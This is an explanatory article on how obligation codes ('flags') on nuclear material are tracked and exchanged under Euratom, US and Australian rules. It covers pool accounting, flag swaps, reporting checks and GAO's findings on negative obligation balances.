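Article 19 of the Euratom regulation requires operators to identify obligated material with a code the Commission gives them. The code must appear in the plant's accounting records, inventory change reports, periodic balances, physical inventory lists, and advance notices of imports and exports.

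The same article allows the operator to physically mix coded material with other material unless the agreement with the supplier specifically prohibits it. A supplier that wants its uranium kept apart therefore has to get that written into the treaty, and the plant would need separate cylinders and production runs to comply. Normally, the operator mixes the uranium and assigns the codes by proportionality.

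Article 19 covers obligations to foreign governments and international organisations, but not those under the safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The regulation covers only nuclear material, so any duties Euratom owes a supplier on equipment need separate records.

When a quantity changes obligation, the operator records both the old and the new code and gives the reason with one of four others:

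| Entry | Reason for the change of obligation |
|---|---|
| BR | Balancing total uranium after blending |
| PR | Material entering or leaving a pool |
| SR | An exchange of obligations or a substitution; needs prior authorisation |
| CR | Any other reason |

Before 2005, operators used the code CR for all of these. According to the guidelines, the Commission split the code so that its staff could tell which operation an entry came from. The operator files one line for each change and the Commission's database generates the matching line, so a gain under one code always has an equal loss under another. All four entries carry over from the old reporting form to the new one, which applies from 16 October 2028.

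### Pool accounting

At a plant that constantly mixes uranium, attaching a supplier's code to every batch takes a lot of work and reveals little about the contents. The regulation therefore allows pool accounting, in which the plant uses a single pool code in its regular reports for all the material in a pool, whatever obligations apply to it. One pool can cover several material balance areas.

Under Article 20, an operator needs the Commission's authorisation before it can use a pool. It must apply in writing, give its reasons and propose how the pool would work. The Commission decides case by case whether the type of plant and its activities justify a pool. The arrangements must still respect equivalence and proportionality, and the Commission can withdraw the authorisation if the operator breaks the conditions. Under the previous regulation, pools were usually based on exchanges of letters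 between the Commission and individual operators.

The operator must know at all times how much material in the pool falls under each obligation, and must send the Commission those totals every month in an electronic pool report. Suppose the enrichment plant in the example is in the EU and all its uranium is in a pool. Its inventory list would show 10.85 tonnes of LEU and 89.15 tonnes of tails, all under the pool code. The flags would appear only in the pool report:

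| Material in the pool | Australian-obligated, tonnes | Other, tonnes | Total, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU at 4.5% | 4.34 | 6.51 | 10.85 |
| Tails at 0.25% | 35.66 | 53.49 | 89.15 |

If the plant then ships 4.34 tonnes of Australian-obligated LEU to a fuel plant, it makes a PR entry to change that quantity from the pool code to the Australian one. The shipment leaves under the Australian code, and the pool's Australian LEU total falls to zero. The plant should be able to load any cylinders whose contents meet the equivalence criteria.

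In one example from the guidelines, an operator moves seven batches of depleted uranium, about 58 tonnes, from code A to pool code Y. After that, the inventory list shows no supplier's code for the cylinders in those batches. An inspector can check that the pool holds the right total of depleted uranium, but must rely on the operator's own ledger for how that total is divided among suppliers.

### Losses and waste

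The example has so far ignored processing losses. If the fabrication plant loses 0.5% of the LEU in unrecoverable scrap and residue, the loss is about 54 kg, and 22 kg of that comes out of the Australian balance.

Proportionality matters here because an operator would often prefer to deduct the whole loss from the obligated balance. That would leave it with 32 kg more unobligated LEU, which it could use with fewer conditions. Under the NRC's instructions, American plants should instead assign obligations to process waste by proportionality, and should not exchange flags with waste to create usable unobligated material.

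American plants use the same transaction form to report shipments and most changes inside the plant, including burn-up, radioactive decay, plutonium production, measured discards and accidental losses. If the material is obligated, they also enter the obligated weights, with a minus sign for a reduction. They must make these entries by the time of the physical inventory, unless the NRC has agreed otherwise.

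Plants discover some losses only when they measure their stock. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, an operator has 175 grams of LEU recorded under code A but finds only 140 grams. It records the missing 35 grams as material unaccounted for, under the same code. The supplier's balance falls even though nobody knows where the material went. The gap may be only a measurement error, but the code alone can't be used to confirm this.

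The official submission to the Australian parliament overstates the case when it describes the flagged material as, at all times, "precisely equivalent to the quantity exported". This is true in the enrichment plant, where 4.34 and 35.66 tonnes add up to the original 40, but not once fuel is burned in a reactor or a plant loses some in processing. The accounts can still provide a balance in which every reduction has an explanation, such as fission, measured waste or an inventory difference.

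### Changes of category

Enrichment, blending and irradiation can move uranium from one accounting category to another, but its obligation code stays the same. The Euratom categories are depleted uranium, natural uranium, uranium enriched to less than 20%, uranium enriched to 20% or more, plutonium and thorium. The operator records the old and new categories and whether the change came from enrichment, blending or something else, such as irradiation.

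In the enrichment example, the operator would move the obligated 40 tonnes out of natural uranium in two entries, 4.34 tonnes into LEU and 35.66 tonnes into depleted uranium. It would make two similar entries for the other 60 tonnes.

Reactor fuel can change category without leaving its assembly. In one example in the guidelines, a power reactor reclassifies 7,394 grams of uranium from LEU to depleted uranium because its uranium-235 content, 46 grams or 0.62%, is below the natural level. A supplier that looked only at its LEU balance would see that fuel disappear, though all of it would still be flagged as depleted uranium.

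Such a change also affects the isotope account. Euratom operators normally report uranium-235 only for enriched uranium, so when fuel drops into the depleted category, the accounts have no place for its remaining uranium-235. In another of the guidelines' examples, an operator moves about 37 tonnes of uranium from LEU to depleted uranium and then writes off its 253 kg of uranium-235, although the isotope is still in the material. After that, the flag applies only to the total weight of uranium.

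The same goes for the 35.66 tonnes of obligated tails, which contain 89 kg of uranium-235 that the depleted-uranium balance does not show. If a plant ran them through its centrifuges again and reduced their uranium-235 content from 0.25% to 0.15%, it would produce about 0.82 tonnes of LEU at 4.5%. All of that LEU would be Australian-obligated because the tails kept their obligation.

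## Exchanging obligations between two stocks

Two holders of equivalent stocks can also exchange obligations without processing any material, through a flag swap. American agencies call this an obligation exchange, and Euratom calls it a code swap.

### What a flag swap changes

A flag swap changes which of two stocks a supplier's conditions apply to. Each stock stays at the same plant, with the same owner and the same mining and customs origins. Other kinds of swap change the owner, location or origin.

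Suppose a utility owns natural UF6 at plant A that came from a Namibian mine and carries a Canadian flag. Another utility owns the same quantity at plant B, from an Australian mine and with an Australian flag. Under the World Nuclear Association's definitions, the first utility would own the following after each type of swap:

| | Plant | Mining origin | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | A | Namibia | Canada |
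| Ownership swap | B | Australia | Australia |
| Flag swap | A | Namibia | Australia |
| Location swap | B | Namibia | Canada |
| Origin swap | A | Australia | Canada |

(A location swap requires both stocks to have the same origin, so for that row the second utility's uranium would have to be Namibian too.)

An ownership swap has the same effect as two sales in opposite directions. The two stocks can be in different chemical forms. A utility that gives up U3O8 and receives UF6 is also buying the conversion work that went into the UF6.

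A location swap combines an ownership swap with a flag swap. The utility ends up with uranium at plant B, where it needs it, and its records still show Namibian uranium under Canada's conditions. Shipping its own uranium there would have had the same result but cost more.

Authorities generally do not allow a swap of origin alone, because it could defeat trade restrictions, which often depend on origin. In 2015 the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees nuclear fuel contracts in the EU, counted Russian uranium acquired through a swap against the same limits as uranium bought directly. An American trade agreement on Russian uranium treated such swaps as circumvention. Two utilities with stocks at the same plant can still get the effect of an origin swap by trading ownership and then trading the obligations back.

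Utilities with more uranium than they need can also lend it to a trader or a fuel plant for interest. If the borrower later returns uranium with a different flag or origin, the loan works like a swap in which the two transfers happen months or years apart.

### Exchanging 400 kg between two plants

Suppose two American plants each hold 1,000 kg of LEU enriched to 4.5%, which contains 45 kg of uranium-235. All of plant A's uranium is Canadian-obligated and all of plant B's is unobligated. Plant A has promised a customer 400 kg of unobligated LEU, so the plants exchange obligations on 400 kg, which contains 18 kg of uranium-235.

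| | Canadian-obligated uranium, kg | Uranium-235 in it, kg | Unobligated uranium, kg | Uranium-235 in it, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A before | 1,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant B before | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 45 |
| **Both plants before** | **1,000** | **45** | **1,000** | **45** |
| Plant A after | 600 | 27 | 400 | 18 |
| Plant B after | 400 | 18 | 600 | 27 |
| **Both plants after** | **1,000** | **45** | **1,000** | **45** |

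Plant A can now ship 400 kg to its customer as unobligated, although the uranium in the cylinders arrived under Canada's conditions. Those conditions apply instead to 400 kg at plant B, which Canada may never have supplied. If plant B's operator later wants to export that uranium, the United States has to treat it as Canadian-obligated.

The swap does not change the Canadian-obligated total for the United States. Canada is unlikely to notice it, because most of the annual reports the United States sends its partners give balances but not the number of exchanges, according to GAO.

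### When the two stocks differ in enrichment

Suppose plant B's 1,000 kg is enriched to only 3%, so it contains 30 kg of uranium-235. If the plants exchanged obligations on equal weights, Canada's conditions would move from 400 kg of uranium containing 18 kg of uranium-235 to 400 kg containing only 12 kg. To match the 18 kg of uranium-235, plant B would have to take on the obligation for 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 kg of uranium.

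| | Before | After an equal-weight swap | After a swap matched on uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated at plant A, kg | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Obligated at plant B, kg | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Total obligated uranium, kg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total obligated uranium-235, kg | 45 | 39 | 45 |

International practice is to match the two stocks by their uranium-235 content. The World Nuclear Association reports that the major authorities assess enriched uranium by its fissile atoms and plutonium by its total weight, whatever its mix of isotopes. An official submission reproduced by the Parliament of Australia gives the same rule for Australian-obligated uranium.

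Even with equal amounts of uranium-235, the two stocks differ in value. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units. With tails at 0.25%, making 400 kg at 4.5% takes about 2,750 units, while making 600 kg at 3% takes about 2,290. Canada's conditions would therefore cover the same amount of uranium-235 but about 17% less enrichment work. When companies trade ownership of LEU at different enrichments, they compare both the natural uranium and the separative work that went into each stock.

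Matching only the weight of uranium-235 would also allow some very bad swaps. Plant A's 400 kg of LEU contains 18 kg of uranium-235, as much as 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium enriched to 90% or about 2,530 kg of natural uranium. Suppliers therefore require both stocks to be in the same category, as Australia does for substitutions in processing. For enriched uranium, authorities also require the two enrichments to be within a set range of each other, though the World Nuclear Association does not give the limits.

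### American and European procedures

US plants report most swaps after making them, but EU plants have to ask beforehand. The table's US column is based on the NRC's August 2020 instructions, and its EU column on the European Commission's 2025 regulation.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Not for like materials between commercial plants | Required |
| Paperwork | A pair of matching Form 741 reports | An electronic request on the form in Annex XVI |
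| Timing | First report by the end of the next working day, second within 10 days | Request before the swap; reply within an agreed period |
| What must match | Material type and quantity | Chemical composition and material form, plus the equivalence criteria under the relevant agreement |
| Reason for the swap | Must fit commercial practice, such as meeting a contract | Detailed justification, with the intended use of the material afterwards |

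In the American procedure, the plant that gives up the obligation uses action code X and the plant that takes it on uses code Y. In NMMSS, these codes mean that no material moved. In the example where both stocks are at 4.5%, each plant would enter code 32 (Canada), enriched uranium, 400,000 grams of uranium and 18,000 grams of uranium-235. They would leave blank the parts of the form that describe a physical shipment.

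The World Nuclear Association wrote in 2015 that the United States had no published procedure for flag swaps. The NRC's 2020 instructions require plants to get written government approval to exchange flags between different types of material, or to exchange flags on irradiated material, which the NRC does not regard as interchangeable. A swap between a commercial plant and an Energy Department site needs written approval from both the NRC and the department. The instructions prohibit plants from swapping the WR code, which marks former Soviet weapons uranium.

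The instructions treat enriched uranium as four separate types, with the boundary between the lowest two at 5%. GAO found two swaps involving uranium slightly above that level, at 5.05% and 5.13%. Officials said rounding may have been the cause, since plants report weights in whole grams and both quantities were small.

The instructions are less clear about plant B's 3% uranium. In 2015 the World Nuclear Association described swaps between different enrichments or quantities as "non-equivalent" and said they needed advance NRC approval. Under the 2020 instructions, uranium at 3% and uranium at 4.5% are the same type, but the two sides must also exchange equal quantities. Swapping 400 kg at 4.5% for 600 kg at 3% exchanges unequal weights of uranium, and swapping 400 kg for 400 kg exchanges unequal weights of uranium-235. Both swaps would seem to need approval.

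A plant must also hold enough obligated material to cover what it gives up, or it ends up with a negative obligation balance.

The European form requires much more information. The operator identifies both material balance areas and lists each batch with its weight, enrichment, chemical composition, and whether it is fresh, irradiated, reprocessed or waste. The operator can supply the batch and container numbers later and does not have to match the two stocks item by item. The justification must be detailed but no longer than 256 characters. Operators have used this form since 16 December 2025.

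The regulation sets no numerical limits for equivalence. The limits depend on the agreement with the supplier, and the Commission tells the operator which conditions apply. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission's 2005 guidelines continue to apply until the Commission adopts updated ones, which are due before the new accounting forms take effect in October 2028.

The World Nuclear Association's 2015 account gives a fuller picture of how European officials decided requests. The Euratom Supply Agency in Brussels checked the contracts and the effect on supply, and the safeguards directorate in Luxembourg checked the obligations. Apart from equivalence and proportionality, they applied five tests:

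- The swap had to help the nuclear industry operate efficiently.
- It had to comply with the EU's international commitments, which included a review of the political aspects.
- The contracts for the material had to be in order.
- The enrichments had to be within certain limits of each other.
- The swap could not reduce the quantity of material under the most restrictive obligations.

The 2025 regulation requires only the Commission's authorisation. It doesn't say whether the Supply Agency still reviews the contracts separately.

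### What the suppliers require

American and European plants do not have to ask Australia or Canada about each domestic swap, because both suppliers have agreed to such swaps in advance. The whole EU counts as one jurisdiction for this purpose, so a swap between a French plant and a German one is domestic.

Australia attaches three conditions to this consent. The two quantities must be equivalent, the swap must not reduce the quality of the material under Australian safeguards, and there must be an operational reason for it. The official Australian submission adds that the obligated quantity must not fall. As an example of an operational reason, it describes a reactor operator with several fuel elements that each contain some Australian-obligated material. The operator could move all the Australian obligations onto one element and have fewer records to keep. The requirement for an operational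 reason seems easy to meet, but it would rule out a swap whose only purpose was to free a particular stock from Australia's conditions.

Canada also allows swaps within the United States and within the EU without prior consent. It relies on annual inventory reports to check that its conditions still cover the right amount of material. In the 4.5% example, the swap would not change Canada's total. If the plants had exchanged equal weights of 4.5% and 3% uranium, a report in kilograms of uranium would also show no change, so Canada would need the uranium-235 figures to see the loss.

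The US agreement with Euratom allows plants in the EU to exchange US obligations without US consent. Russia does not normally require consent for domestic exchanges either. All these supplier positions are as the World Nuclear Association described them in 2015. The confidential administrative arrangements may contain further conditions.

### How often American plants swap flags, and why

GAO counted 817 flag swaps between American facilities from October 2003, when the national database began tracking obligations, to the end of November 2015.

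| Year | Swaps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 (October to December) | 18 | 18 |
| 2004 | 65 | 83 |
| 2005 | 66 | 149 |
| 2006 | 78 | 227 |
| 2007 | 107 | 334 |
| 2008 | 82 | 416 |
| 2009 | 89 | 505 |
| 2010 | 63 | 568 |
| 2011 | 70 | 638 |
| 2012 | 66 | 704 |
| 2013 | 51 | 755 |
| 2014 | 38 | 793 |
| 2015 (to November) | 24 | 817 |

Commercial plants made 802 of these swaps and Energy Department contractors made 14. The remaining one involved a company that does both commercial and government work. GAO identified only eight commercial plants and two government sites that took part.

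Almost all the swaps involved LEU or natural uranium. Only two involved plutonium, and only two involved depleted uranium. About 92% of the swaps concerned Australian or Canadian obligations, and 3% concerned material with obligations to several countries.

In 99% of swaps, one side gave up obligated material and the other gave up unobligated material. The number of swaps therefore depended on how much unobligated uranium was available. USEC, later renamed Centrus, made the most swaps. It ran the enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Its officials attributed the 2007 peak to high demand for LEU. They attributed the later decline to weaker demand and to the closure of Paducah in May 2013, which reduced the supply of unobligated LEU. But the number of swaps had already fallen from 107 in 2007 to 66 in 2012, so the closure can explain only the last part of the decline.

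Most commercial swaps were made to meet delivery contracts. A utility may specify the flag it wants years before delivery, and if the plant has no uranium with that flag when the delivery is due, it can swap with a plant that does. Some customers asked for unobligated LEU because they would otherwise have to keep a separate inventory for each obligation. Others wanted obligations from particular countries. Swaps also avoided the cost and risk of transporting uranium between plants. One company told GAO it "could not operate" without swaps.

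According to the World Nuclear Association, utilities also exchange obligations when they don't have enough uranium with the same obligations for a full load of reactor fuel. They swap until all the fuel assemblies carry the same obligations, which saves work later because reprocessing plants ask for fuel with only one set.

Thirteen of the government's own 14 swaps allowed contractors to empty a vault at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. These swaps transferred the obligations to material elsewhere, which left the material in the vault unobligated and easier to relocate. The other government swap transferred an obligation on plutonium to a facility under IAEA safeguards at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Three of the commercial swaps preserved unobligated fuel for making tritium.

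The figure of 817 leaves out swaps within a single facility. Some plants exchange flags between different customers' accounts and do not report this to NMMSS, because the facility's total does not change. GAO could not determine how many of these swaps there were, though one company said they happened frequently. The omission does not matter to a supplier that only wants to know how much obligated material a country holds. Anyone trying to find out which customer had used Canadian-obligated uranium would need the plant's own records.

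### Swaps between countries

An international flag swap needs consent from every supplier whose obligations are involved and from the authorities at both locations. If plant B were in France, the exchange of 400 kg at 4.5% would need consent from Canada, the United States and Euratom. If plant B's uranium were Australian-obligated, Australia would also have to consent.

Suppliers have good reason to treat such a swap differently from a domestic one:

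| | Canadian-obligated before, kg | Canadian-obligated after, kg | Unobligated before, kg | Unobligated after, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (United States) | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Plant B (France) | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |

Canada's worldwide total is still 1,000 kg, but the United States now has 400 kg less under Canadian conditions and 400 kg more that it could use for military purposes. Canada would have had a say over a shipment of Canadian-obligated uranium to France. The swap has the same effect on Canada's accounts as such a shipment, although no cylinder has crossed the Atlantic.

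The United States considers an international swap only if the companies cannot get the same result through an ownership swap or domestic flag swaps. It then applies five main tests, as the World Nuclear Association summarised them in 2015:

- The swap must not weaken American non-proliferation controls on nuclear material.
- It must not increase the proliferation risk in any country or assist a transaction that raises such concerns.
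- The quantity and isotopic composition of the material under American controls must be equivalent afterwards.
- The swap must be consistent with American export licensing, consent procedures and other legal commitments.
- The United States would have approved a physical shipment of the material.

The third test is arithmetic, and for the last, officials judge the swap as if it were an export. The second is much more open-ended because it depends on the countries and companies involved.

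Canada also decides case by case and follows a similar policy. The EU applies much the same criteria to international swaps as to domestic ones, and its new request form has a space for a plant outside the EU. Russia usually requires consent if its material is covered by a cooperation agreement with the country that holds it.

Australia once refused all international swaps of its obligated material. After long negotiations, it agreed with Euratom in 1993 on a procedure for considering them case by case. When Australian officials wrote their submission to parliament, they had received one application and no such swap had taken place. In 2015, the World Nuclear Association still described international swaps as very rare.

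### Whether consent should be easier

The nuclear industry wants governments to approve more swaps automatically. The World Nuclear Association argues that a swap transfers obligations without reducing them, so it does not weaken non-proliferation controls. Case-by-case approval makes fuel planning difficult, because a utility cannot tell whether consent will come in time or at all. According to the association, utilities have abandoned many possible swaps for this reason. It gives no figures, and the abandoned swaps would be hard to count because a swap that nobody requests leaves no record.

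The association also thinks that utilities rarely request international swaps because the procedure is slow and uncertain, and that governments have not simplified it because they receive so few requests.

The association proposes two rules. First, based on EU practice, authorities should reject a swap that reduces the quantity or quality of material under the most restrictive obligations. Second, they should automatically approve a swap if the companies could get exactly the same result in another permitted way, for example by exchanging ownership and shipping the uranium. The association argues that if the only difference is the cost of transport and guards, refusing the swap does nothing for non-proliferation.

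The second rule is persuasive where the supplier has already consented to the shipment. Canada's treaty with the United Kingdom, for example, gives this consent for LEU going to listed countries. A British company may therefore ship Canadian-obligated LEU to one of those countries without asking Canada, so Canada loses little by letting the company transfer only the obligation there instead.

The argument is weaker where a shipment would itself need case-by-case consent. Under the American test, officials must already decide whether they would have approved the shipment, which they cannot do without looking at the destination and the intended use. Automatic approval of the swap would then remove a check that applied to the shipment. The industry's point that swaps do not reduce obligations also holds only for the worldwide total. An international swap lowers one country's obligated balance,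 and the supplier may trust one government more than the other.

Suppliers also have political reasons to be cautious about flag swaps, which are hard to explain to the public and were central to allegations about the German company Nukem in 1988.

The association's complaint about unclear criteria is stronger. A government can publish its enrichment limits, what counts as an operational reason and its deadline for answering, and still decide each international swap individually. The NRC has published much of this for swaps within the United States. The EU's new form lists the information operators must submit, but they still have to ask the Commission which specific conditions their swap must meet.

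## Reporting, reconciling and correcting the accounts

A flag swap moves no uranium, so the only record of it is a pair of reports in a database. When uranium is shipped, somebody can count the cylinders, but their flags still exist only in the accounts. A supplier therefore depends on plants to report promptly and on governments to notice when a report is wrong.

### How American plants report

About 420 companies, universities and government sites sent data to NMMSS when GAO examined the system in 2016, but only 169 of these facilities held obligated material. The system processed about a million transaction records a year and cost about $4 million to run.

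Under the NRC's instructions, a plant that ships uranium must file its half of Form 741 by the close of business on the next working day. The receiving plant must file its half within ten days of the material's arrival. Plants must report quantities as small as 1 gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, or 1 kg of foreign-obligated source material.

The receiver must also confirm the quantity. Its staff typically check the items and seals, weigh the containers and, where appropriate, measure the uranium itself. If the shipper's and receiver's figures differ by a statistically significant amount, they must find the cause and correct it.

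This arrangement works best for shipments within the United States, where two plants report independently. For an import, the American importer fills in both halves of the form. For an export, NMMSS generates the receiver's half from the American shipper's figures, and the shipper has to report the foreign plant's figures only if they differ significantly from its own. Except in that case, both halves for an import or export come from one company's figures, so a match between them is not an independent check.

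### How the database checks the reports

NMMSS first checks submitted reports automatically. When GAO reported, the system had 550 types of edit check, which test whether a report is complete and properly formatted, and 74 types of compatibility check, which test whether the shipper and receiver submitted the same information. The government also gives plants free software that runs edit checks on their reports before they submit them.

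These checks catch typing errors and omissions, but not a mistake that appears in both reports. If a shipper enters Canadian-obligated uranium under Australia's code, the receiver will normally copy the code, and the two reports will match.

NMMSS staff then reconcile the accounts by comparing the inventory and obligation balances each plant reports with the balances they have calculated from its transactions. Energy Department contractors report their inventories by 30 September, and staff close those accounts by 15 November. Commercial plants reconcile at least once a year, and some twice. When the balances differ, staff look for the cause, which can be as simple as a receiver's report arriving before the shipper's. The plant may file another transaction form to correct its records.

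Reconciliation is a stronger check on the quantity of uranium than on the obligations attached to it. A plant can weigh its cylinders to confirm that it holds 1,000 kg of LEU, but it cannot measure how much of that is Canadian-obligated. If its ledger lists 200 kg as Canadian-obligated, the plant can only check that figure against other records.

NMMSS also compares its import entries with the partner's two notices of each shipment and with the partner's export records, which the United States obtains through the IAEA. This comparison is especially useful for imports because it adds figures that the importer did not write. Until January 2012, the notices were kept as documents outside the database.

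### What the supplier governments receive

Once a year, NMMSS adds up each partner's obligated balances across all American plants. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sends each partner its total and a summary of the year's imports and exports. The partner compares these figures with its own records.

The totals cover the whole country, so errors at different plants can cancel out. If one plant records 50 kg too little under Canada's code and another records 50 kg too much, the total reported to Canada is still correct.

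Plants in the European Union report inventory changes to the European Commission every month, so the Commission may learn of a shipment weeks after it happened. An American plant must report a shipment by the next working day.

Canada relies on its partners' annual inventory lists to check its balances. Australia's accounts begin with the weight of each export. ASNO notifies the authority in the destination country, which confirms that the shipment has arrived. In March 2024, a driver overseas returned from a break to find a broken seal and an open door on a container of Australian uranium. ASNO worked with the local regulator, which assured it that all the material was accounted for.

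ASNO then has to combine its partners' reports, which come in different formats, and it describes this work as labour-intensive. In 2023 it began developing a common format with several partners. It is also working on machine-readable reports, which it expects to reduce human error.

A comparison of annual totals would not be enough to confirm that every shipment arrived. ASNO publishes exports in tonnes of U3O8, which is about 84.8% uranium by weight, and transfers between countries in tonnes of uranium. The 2023 figures, converted to the same unit, are:

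| Destination | Exports, tonnes U3O8 | Exports, tonnes uranium | Transfers to conversion plants, tonnes uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2,007 | 1,702 | 1,969 |
| Europe | 1,211 | 1,027 | 1,263 |
| United States | 2,119 | 1,797 | 1,662 |
| **Total** | **5,338** | **4,527** | **4,894** |

Conversion plants appear to have received 367 tonnes more than Australia exported. The transfer figures count movements completed during the year, so they would include uranium that was still at sea when 2023 began. They may also include Australian-obligated uranium that moved from one partner country to another. ASNO therefore has to match individual consignments to find a missing shipment.

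The mix of destinations also changes from year to year. The United States took 40% of Australia's uranium exports in 2023 and 67% of the 4,869 tonnes exported in 2024, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026 Uranium and Thorium* (2026). Canada took 17% in 2024 and Europe took 16%.

### Australia's published balances

ASNO publishes a worldwide balance for each type of Australian-obligated material and lists the places that hold it, but not how much each holds. The figures below are for 31 December 2023 and are not the newest, because ASNO has since released its 2024–25 report.

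| Material | Tonnes | Where it is held |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Russia, South Korea, UK, US |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 | Canada, China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, UK, US |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 | China, EU, Japan, UK, US |
| LEU | 21,547 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, Ukraine, US |
| Irradiated plutonium | 232 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, US |
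| Separated plutonium | 11.1 | EU, Japan, UK |
| **Published total** | **238,741** | |

The rows add up to about 238,751 tonnes, ten more than the published total. They would match if the figure for separated plutonium were 1.1 tonnes instead of 11.1, so a misprint probably explains the difference. Ten tonnes is trivial compared with the amount of uranium, but separated plutonium is the most sensitive material in the table, and ten tonnes of it would be enough for a very large number of weapons.

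Since the end of 2020, the depleted uranium balance has grown by 9,859 tonnes and the LEU balance by 1,629 tonnes, while the quantity in enrichment plants has fallen by 1,986 tonnes.

Ukraine appears in the table under LEU but not under plutonium. Ukrainian reactors received 166 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium in 2023. Plants may not record the plutonium that forms in fuel until the fuel leaves the reactor, so the missing plutonium entry could mean that the fuel was still fresh or in use.

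Treaty changes can also alter what counts as a transfer in the reports. Australia's agreement with Euratom covered the United Kingdom until the end of 2020. Shipments from a Dutch enrichment plant to a British deconversion plant used to be internal to Euratom, but now count as transfers between two partners.

Australia also has to account for other countries' obligations. At the end of 2023 it held foreign-obligated LEU containing about 251 kg of uranium-235, highly enriched uranium containing 721 grams of uranium-235, and 1.2 kg of plutonium. It also held 10.7 tonnes of obligated heavy water and deuterium, which are not nuclear material but which some reactors use to slow neutrons. ASNO gives the uranium-235 weight for this enriched uranium but only the total uranium weight for Australian-obligated LEU overseas, so the overseas figures do not show how much uranium-235 is under Australia's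 conditions.

### How a balance becomes negative

A plant has a negative obligation balance when its books show that it has passed on more obligated material than it held. GAO compares this to writing a cheque before the money to cover it is in the account.

Suppose a plant holds 1,000 kg of LEU, of which 200 kg is Canadian-obligated. A customer is due 300 kg of Canadian-obligated LEU, so the plant ships it from stock and waits for a delivery to cover the 100 kg shortfall.

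| | LEU at the plant, kg | Canadian-obligated, kg | Unobligated, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shipment | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| After shipping 300 kg under Canada's code | 700 | −100 | 800 |
| After receiving 150 kg under Canada's code | 850 | 50 | 800 |

Between the shipment and the delivery, the books show 800 kg of unobligated LEU at a plant that holds only 700 kg. If the customer is another American plant, it now has 300 kg under Canada's code. Adding the first plant's balance of −100 kg gives 200 kg, the same national total as before, so Canada's annual report would not reveal the problem.

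Canada loses nothing in this example, because its conditions temporarily apply to 100 kg more LEU than they should. But if the customer exported all 300 kg before the delivery arrived, the national balance would be −100 kg, and the United States would have reported exporting Canadian-obligated LEU that it never had.

The opposite shortage is worse for the supplier. Suppose the plant started with 800 kg of Canadian-obligated LEU and 200 kg of unobligated LEU, then shipped 300 kg as unobligated:

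| | LEU at the plant, kg | Canadian-obligated, kg | Unobligated, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shipment | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| After shipping 300 kg as unobligated | 700 | 800 | −100 |

The plant still reports 800 kg under Canada's code but has only 700 kg of uranium. The other 100 kg has left the plant without Canada's conditions attached, and a recipient could use it for military purposes without knowing that anything was wrong. To correct the accounts, the plant needs another 100 kg of unobligated LEU.

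GAO does not separate these two cases, but the second helps explain why it connected negative balances with the shrinking American stock of unobligated LEU. Energy Department officials said they would transfer unobligated LEU from the national security inventory if a plant could not cover a shortfall itself. That transfer would fix the second case directly, but in the first the plant would still have to exchange the unobligated LEU for Canadian-obligated LEU held elsewhere.

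Some negative balances occur only because deliveries and shipments have different reporting deadlines. Suppose the plant in the first example received its 150 kg on Monday and shipped the 300 kg on Tuesday. It would have to report the shipment by Wednesday, but could wait until the following week to report the delivery. Until it did, NMMSS would show −100 kg, although the plant had 50 kg of Canadian-obligated LEU left.

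### What the auditors found

Department officials told GAO that 17 of the 169 facilities that held obligated material, about 10%, had carried negative balances between reconciliations. Fifteen were commercial plants and two were Energy Department sites. The officials attributed six cases to business practice, mainly at enrichment and fuel fabrication plants that had to deliver material with a particular flag before they had received it, and the other eleven to short reporting delays.

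One of those eleven lasted much longer than a reporting delay. A commercial plant had a negative balance of foreign-obligated LEU from February 2006 to August 2007. It had assigned too many obligations to its outgoing shipments, which suggests that its customers had treated too much uranium as obligated. The plant reconciled with NMMSS twice a year, but the negative balance remained after three reconciliations. The plant corrected it by taking on obligated LEU in a swap with another plant.

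GAO also tested the records of all 817 swaps it had counted. The material types, weights and obligation codes from the two sides nearly always matched. The errors it did find had got past different checks:

| Error | What should have caught it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Five swaps from 2004 to 2009 had different dates in the two reports | The compatibility rule that both dates must match | NMMSS did not detect the mismatches; an edit check added in March 2013 now covers them |
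| Two swaps involved uranium slightly above the 5% enrichment limit | A check on enrichment, which NMMSS did not have | Staff planned one after GAO raised the issue |
| One plant had a negative LEU balance for 18 months | Reconciliation | Three reconciliations passed before the plant corrected it |

The enrichment errors may have been harmless, since rounding alone could produce them. For example, 39 grams of uranium enriched to exactly 5% contains 1.95 grams of uranium-235. If the plant rounds that to 2 grams, the enrichment appears to be 5.13%, the same as in one of the two swaps.

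The long negative balance is harder to dismiss, because annual reconciliation was the department's main control on such balances. Officials said that none had lasted past a reconciliation since 2010, and NNSA had added edit checks to detect them. GAO could not verify this because some obligation data in NMMSS included later corrections to the original entries, so the auditors could not reconstruct which plants had been negative in earlier years.

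GAO's matching tests show that the two parties to a swap reported the same thing, which is good evidence against careless data entry, but they do not show that either plant had enough obligated material to make the swap.

### What GAO recommended and what changed

GAO recommended that NNSA and the NRC state in their guidance when a plant may have a negative obligation balance, and that they build a warning into NMMSS for when the stock of unobligated LEU is particularly low.

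Neither agency had documented when a negative balance was acceptable, although under an internal NNSA procedure, both sides of a swap were supposed to verify that they had enough material. Department officials discouraged negative balances at training sessions but told GAO that nothing prohibited them. Some plant operators said they did not know what the rule was.

NNSA replied that it had no authority over negative balances that arose from commercial practice before the end of a reconciliation period, and deferred to the NRC. It also said that existing monitoring and a plan it updated every two years would give enough notice of changes in the stock of unobligated LEU. GAO answered that the stock had fallen by about 10% in one year, so more frequent monitoring might become necessary.

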